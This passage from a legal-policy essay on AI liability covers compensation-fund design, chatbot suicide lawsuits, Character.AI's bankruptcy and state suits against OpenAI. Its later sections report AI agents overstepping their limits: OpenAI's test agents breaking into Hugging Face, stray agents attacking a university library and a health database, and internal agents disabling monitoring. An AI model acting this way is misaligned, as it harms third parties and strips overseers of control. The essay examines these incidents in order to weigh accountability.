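### What a workable fund needs

The same agency runs both vaccine funds, so their results probably differ because of their rules. Special masters of a court decide claims in the 1986 programme, whereas the department that promoted the emergency products decides claims under the PREP Act. The 1986 programme pays for claimants' lawyers, who can gather records and meet deadlines, and claimants can appeal to two courts. A tax provides the 1986 programme with steady income, while the PREP Act fund depends on appropriations from Congress and received its first direct one only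 in the 2022 fiscal year.

These features don't explain the whole difference, because the 1986 programme also has a fuller injury table and a lower standard of proof, and gives people three years to file. They also aren't enough by themselves, since the 1986 programme has independent judges and billions in reserve, yet people wait years because Congress fixed the number of special masters. A better law would let that number rise with the caseload and payments rise with prices, without a new vote in Congress.

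The right procedure also depends on the size of the claims. Let *A* be the payment for a valid claim, *f* the share of claims that are false, and *k* the cost of checking one. Even a perfect check saves only *fA* per claim on average, so it is worth making only if

*k < fA*

Suppose a faulty shopping agent wrongly charges a million people $200 each, and 5% of claimants were never charged. Checking claims would save at most $10 per claim on average, so a check that cost more than that would lose money. The vaccine programme's procedure would be too slow and expensive for these claims. At 1,300 decisions a year, the last customer would wait about 770 years, and lawyers' fees at the 2025 rate would total $44 billion, compared with $200 million in losses.

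The fund should instead use the developer's records to pay people automatically, so that nobody goes unpaid because they missed a deadline or lost a receipt. An independent adjudicator would set the standard payment and audit a sample of accounts. The fund could pay one team of lawyers to represent all the customers, and a court could review the payment formula once. The fund would need enough cash to pay everyone within weeks. Someone with an unusual loss, such as a tenant evicted because the charge emptied a bank account, should be able to ask for an individual decision. The fund should not set a minimum loss that excludes the $200 claims, because the developer would then pay nothing for a $200 million mistake.

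If an AI system kills a hundred people, individual hearings make sense. If each award were $1.27 million, checking every claim would be worthwhile at up to $12,700 per claim, even if only 1% of claims were false. Eight special masters working at the vaccine programme's pace could decide a hundred claims in about a month. Providing each family with a lawyer at $44,000 would cost $4.4 million. One hearing could settle whether the system caused the disaster, so that families would not have to prove it separately. The special masters would then consider each family's losses, and any family could appeal.

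The size of the awards would matter most. The vaccine programme's fixed payment would give the families $25 million in total, while the September 11 fund's average would give them $127 million. Many families would refuse the smaller sum and sue if the law allowed it. If the law barred lawsuits, they would bear most of the loss themselves. The fund could keep enough in reserve for an accident of this size and collect more from developers after a larger one, as the nuclear industry's scheme would from reactor owners. Any limit on awards should rise with inflation from the start, because a sum set in 2027 will be worth less to the families of people killed in 2050.

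## What lawsuits have changed at AI companies so far

AI companies' responses to lawsuits now provide evidence about the effects of liability, alongside the earlier cases of vaccines and light aircraft. Families have been suing chatbot companies since 2024, and state governments began suing OpenAI in June 2026. By now, companies should have withdrawn some useful products if lawsuits suppress them, or redesigned products if lawsuits make them safer. Companies have mostly changed what they offer to minors while continuing to release more capable systems to everyone else.

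### The chatbot cases

Character.AI lets people chat with bots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters. In 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida allowed her product liability claim to proceed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the court treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it. Under that distinction, a product liability claim could rest on a missing age check but not on a character's bleak view of life.

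The distinction matters because American law makes it very hard to sue over speech. According to Gabrielle Tran's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* (2026), the judge observed that the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind most chatbots). Tran also found that no developer had seriously relied on Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability, in a case about AI-generated text. When a radio host sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement, OpenAI won under ordinary defamation law. Tran thinks developers avoid testing the free speech and Section 230 defences because a court might reject both at once.

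Character.AI agreed to settle five cases in early 2026, including Garcia's, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). As a result, no jury decided whether the app was defective or caused the boy's death. The *Garcia* decision is still the clearest ruling that a chatbot app can be a product, but it came early in the case, and other courts don't have to follow it.

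The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility and says, in a defence quoted by the Washington think tank AEI, that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to people he trusted, crisis lines and other help. The family could reply that if ChatGPT detected the danger that often, it should have ended the conversation. Families in such cases can use chat logs to show which model was involved, but a court must still decide whether the conversations caused a death that might have happened without them.

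*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports that California courts were coordinating 33 lawsuits against OpenAI by 1 December 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own states' courts. They mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe without good grounds (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege, for example, that the products encouraged violence and suicide and gave dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They also accuse the company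 of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

A state can win a lawsuit over misleading claims without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) credits this approach with winning $942 million from Meta. But a company can reduce its exposure to such lawsuits by promising less, without making its product safer. The states suing OpenAI have partly addressed this by seeking court orders that would change how ChatGPT works, as well as penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict self-improving AI unless developers can show that it is aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A court hearing a consumer protection case may be reluctant to go that far.

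Florida's complaint against OpenAI has ten counts and names Sam Altman personally. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* describes the two product liability counts as the most consequential. Including Florida's, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims at the same time, and they may well disagree.

| Case | Court | Main claims | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
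| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Federal court, Florida | Defective product | Settled after the court let the claim proceed |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | State court, San Francisco | ChatGPT contributed to a suicide | Pending; OpenAI denies responsibility |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | Each state's own court | Misleading safety claims, harm to children | Pending since October |
| California v. OpenAI | State court, San Francisco | Public nuisance, unfair competition | Pending since November |

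### The product changes that followed

In the table below, which shows how companies responded to lawsuits, a "safer design" keeps the service but reduces a danger, a "changed service" gives some users something different, and a "withdrawal" ends the service for some users.

| Date | Change | Type |
|---|---|---|
| After the first suits | Character.AI adds pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources | Safer design |
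| Announced 29 October 2025, effective 24 November | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for users under 18 | Withdrawal for minors |
| Same announcement | Character.AI lets those users create one-time stories and videos instead | Changed service |
| After Florida's suit of June 2026 | OpenAI says it is adding age prediction and tools for parents | Safer design |
| August 2026 | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails and parental controls | Changed service |
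| In place by October 2026 | OpenAI lists break reminders and age-appropriate model protections | Safer design |

Of these changes, Character.AI's ban on chat for teenagers most resembles the vaccine withdrawals of 1984, but it removed only one feature for one age group. The Kentucky Attorney General's Office, which has sued the company, says the ban was not complete and alleges that the app lacks effective age checks and parental controls. If children can still chat by giving a false age, the company has withdrawn less than it announced.

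Character.AI banned teenagers from open-ended chat in late 2025, but the timing doesn't show that lawsuits caused the ban. The company kept offering it to them after Garcia sued in 2024. Three more suits reached federal courts in Colorado and New York in mid-September 2025. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children that month, and a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors followed in October, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) linked the ban to both lawsuits and regulatory pressure.

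New state laws are another possible cause of these changes. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to prepare for users in crisis, make certain disclosures and prevent sexually explicit content involving minors. A company that had to meet these requirements in California might change its product everywhere, even if no one had sued. Newspaper coverage of the deaths could also have driven parents away. The effects of the lawsuits are hard to separate from these other pressures because reporters and legislators learned much of what they knew about the cases from the lawsuits.

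It is also unclear whether lawsuits caused OpenAI's changes. ChatGPT for Teens appeared two months before the eight states sued, so their complaints can't have caused it, although Florida and many families had already sued. In its October statement, OpenAI described its age-specific protections as ones "that many other AI products lack". If that is true, and those products have attracted fewer lawsuits, liability may have made a difference. But OpenAI also has more users, money and public attention than most of its rivals, and the statement was part of its defence.

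There is less evidence that lawsuits are holding back AI for adults. OpenAI began rolling out Dots, a system of autonomous agents in ChatGPT, on 1 October 2026. By then Florida had sued the company over ChatGPT, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Nothing OpenAI has announced suggests that the threat of lawsuits led it to delay Dots or limit the agents' freedom, though this is possible.

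Whether any of these changes made users safer is unknown. No company appears to have published figures on harm before and after them. For Character.AI's ban, the useful figures would include how many minors stayed by giving a false age and how many moved to another chatbot. Let *e* be the share who stayed, *m* the share who moved and *r* the risk of the new chatbot relative to the old one. The share of the original risk that remains is

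*e + rm*

If 30% of users stayed on Character.AI and 40% moved to an equally risky chatbot, 70% of the risk would remain. If the new chatbot were half as risky, 50% of the risk would remain. Counting only the users who left Character.AI would make the ban look equally successful in both cases.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, which owns Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. Character Technologies wants to complete a sale by the end of the year and says it will wind down the platform if it doesn't.

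Character.AI gave several causes for its bankruptcy, so the case does not prove that lawsuits destroy AI startups. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* emphasizes development costs. The chief executive, Colin Adams, cited "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

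Character.AI also had to compete with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and both its founders had returned to Google. Its decision to stop teenagers from chatting, a safety measure, may have contributed to its failure by reducing revenue. Outsiders cannot tell how much the lawsuits mattered without figures for the company's legal bills and its income from minors. The company said the lawsuits were part of the problem, and more were being filed. Gibbs Mura's *Character.AI Lawsuits for Child and Teen Harm* describes one that the law firm filed on 13 August 2026, two months before the bankruptcy.

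The immediate effect for plaintiffs is delay, because a bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against the company. People with unpaid claims must then seek a share of what it has left, usually after lenders with security over its assets. The company reported assets of between $50 million and $100 million and debts of more than $50 million. Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property. The licence isn't exclusive, so the company would still be free to sell other things.

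If the company had only that $20 million to distribute, owed $50 million to ordinary creditors and had no secured lenders, each creditor would get 40 cents on the dollar. If families then proved another $50 million of claims, everyone would get 20 cents. Liability insurance or a better sale could increase these payouts. Families whose cases also name Google as a defendant can pursue it too, because the pause normally protects only the bankrupt company.

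This is a small example of the judgment-proof problem, in which a defendant can't pay the damages it owes. CNN reports that investors once valued Character.AI at $1 billion, but a family whose claim comes after the money is gone can't collect. Larger damages would not help such a family, and would do little to deter a company that already expected to fail. Compulsory insurance might have helped, if an insurer had been willing to cover chatbots for teenagers.

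The bankruptcy has given states another way to influence the product. On 14 October, dozens of attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They have reserved the right to object. A buyer may therefore have to accept safety conditions, and may pay less for the business as a result. The states are also concerned about users' conversations with the chatbots, because the company could sell them as an asset.

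### The Hugging Face break-in as a test of liability

The chatbot lawsuits mostly concern users harmed by a product they chose. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a better example of harm to third parties, because Hugging Face played no part in OpenAI's test and could not have made OpenAI's agents safer. There was also no criminal user to share the blame.

Hugging Face lost control of some of its systems and data for several days, and its staff presumably spent a lot of time investigating and making repairs. Porcaro judged the damage reported that month fairly benign. Other victims of stray agents have lost even less. A complaint by four nonprofits, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lists an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and unauthorised access to an Australian government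 health database. A police spam filter caught Anthropic's false murder tip, and Kahn adds that the company's agent never completed the visa applications.

Losses like these are usually too small to justify a private lawsuit, which may be why a state and a group of nonprofits have brought the main cases over agents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), citing the BBC, describes the suit as apparently the first by a state over the break-in at Hugging Face. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that its safety promises were deceptive.

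Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, meaning a danger or interference that affects the public at large, because they put infrastructure and institutions at risk. He also argues that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law. He wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices, impose civil penalties and make it give up any profits from the risky conduct (Bot Mutiny and Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

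Neither theory depends on Hugging Face having lost much money. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the harm as the public having to pay to protect itself from unsafe experiments. If the court accepts this, California will be able to penalise a near miss without the large compensatory award that American law usually requires for large punitive damages. But the penalties would punish OpenAI without compensating Hugging Face.

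OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That is a fair point about the industry, but it is a weak defence because a danger doesn't become reasonable when competitors share it. The nonprofits have avoided the objection by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well. They are seeking only a court order, and they argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems. A broader order would require a judge to act more like a regulator of AI development, a role for which courts are poorly equipped.

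| Legal theory | Who could use it | Main obstacle in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Hugging Face | Proving careless containment and a loss that courts compensate |
| Product liability | People harmed by a defective product | OpenAI was testing the model and had not sold it |
| Public nuisance | California | Showing a broad enough danger to the public |
| Unfair competition | California, nonprofits | Proving unlawful, unfair or deceptive conduct |
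| Federal hacking law | Prosecutors, and sometimes the hacked company | Proving intent |

Experts see the clearest gap in the last row, because OpenAI's staff apparently intended only to run a test. Stanciuc reports that Weil fears an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody would be liable under existing law.

That is too sweeping if it includes civil claims, because negligence requires only carelessness. A company that lets experimental agents reach other people's computers could hardly call a break-in after July 2026 unforeseeable. Claims will be harder when the developer took every precaution it knew of, or when the victim's only loss is a week of disruption. Several bills in Congress would make such claims easier.

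The gap is different when a person misuses a model. A woman has sued OpenAI in Florida over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In March 2026 the White House recommended that states not hold developers liable when third parties use their models unlawfully. Such a rule would probably defeat state-law claims like hers but not Hugging Face's, because no outsider was misusing OpenAI's agents.

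OpenAI says that since the break-in it has strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. It had made these changes to how it works by the time California sued. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed, but so may publicity and the questions 15 states put to the company, as described in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In October the White House told developers to help repair any damage their agents had done, which could get victims help sooner than a lawsuit would.

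Some of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own disclosures. Bonta's complaint cites the company's report that internal agents had disabled monitoring, and a later research paper finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The eight states had already quoted OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face. These complaints might lead developers to publish less, although Bonta also criticizes OpenAI for lacking transparency. If courts treated prompt disclosure as a reason to reduce penalties, developers would risk less by reporting what their agents had done.
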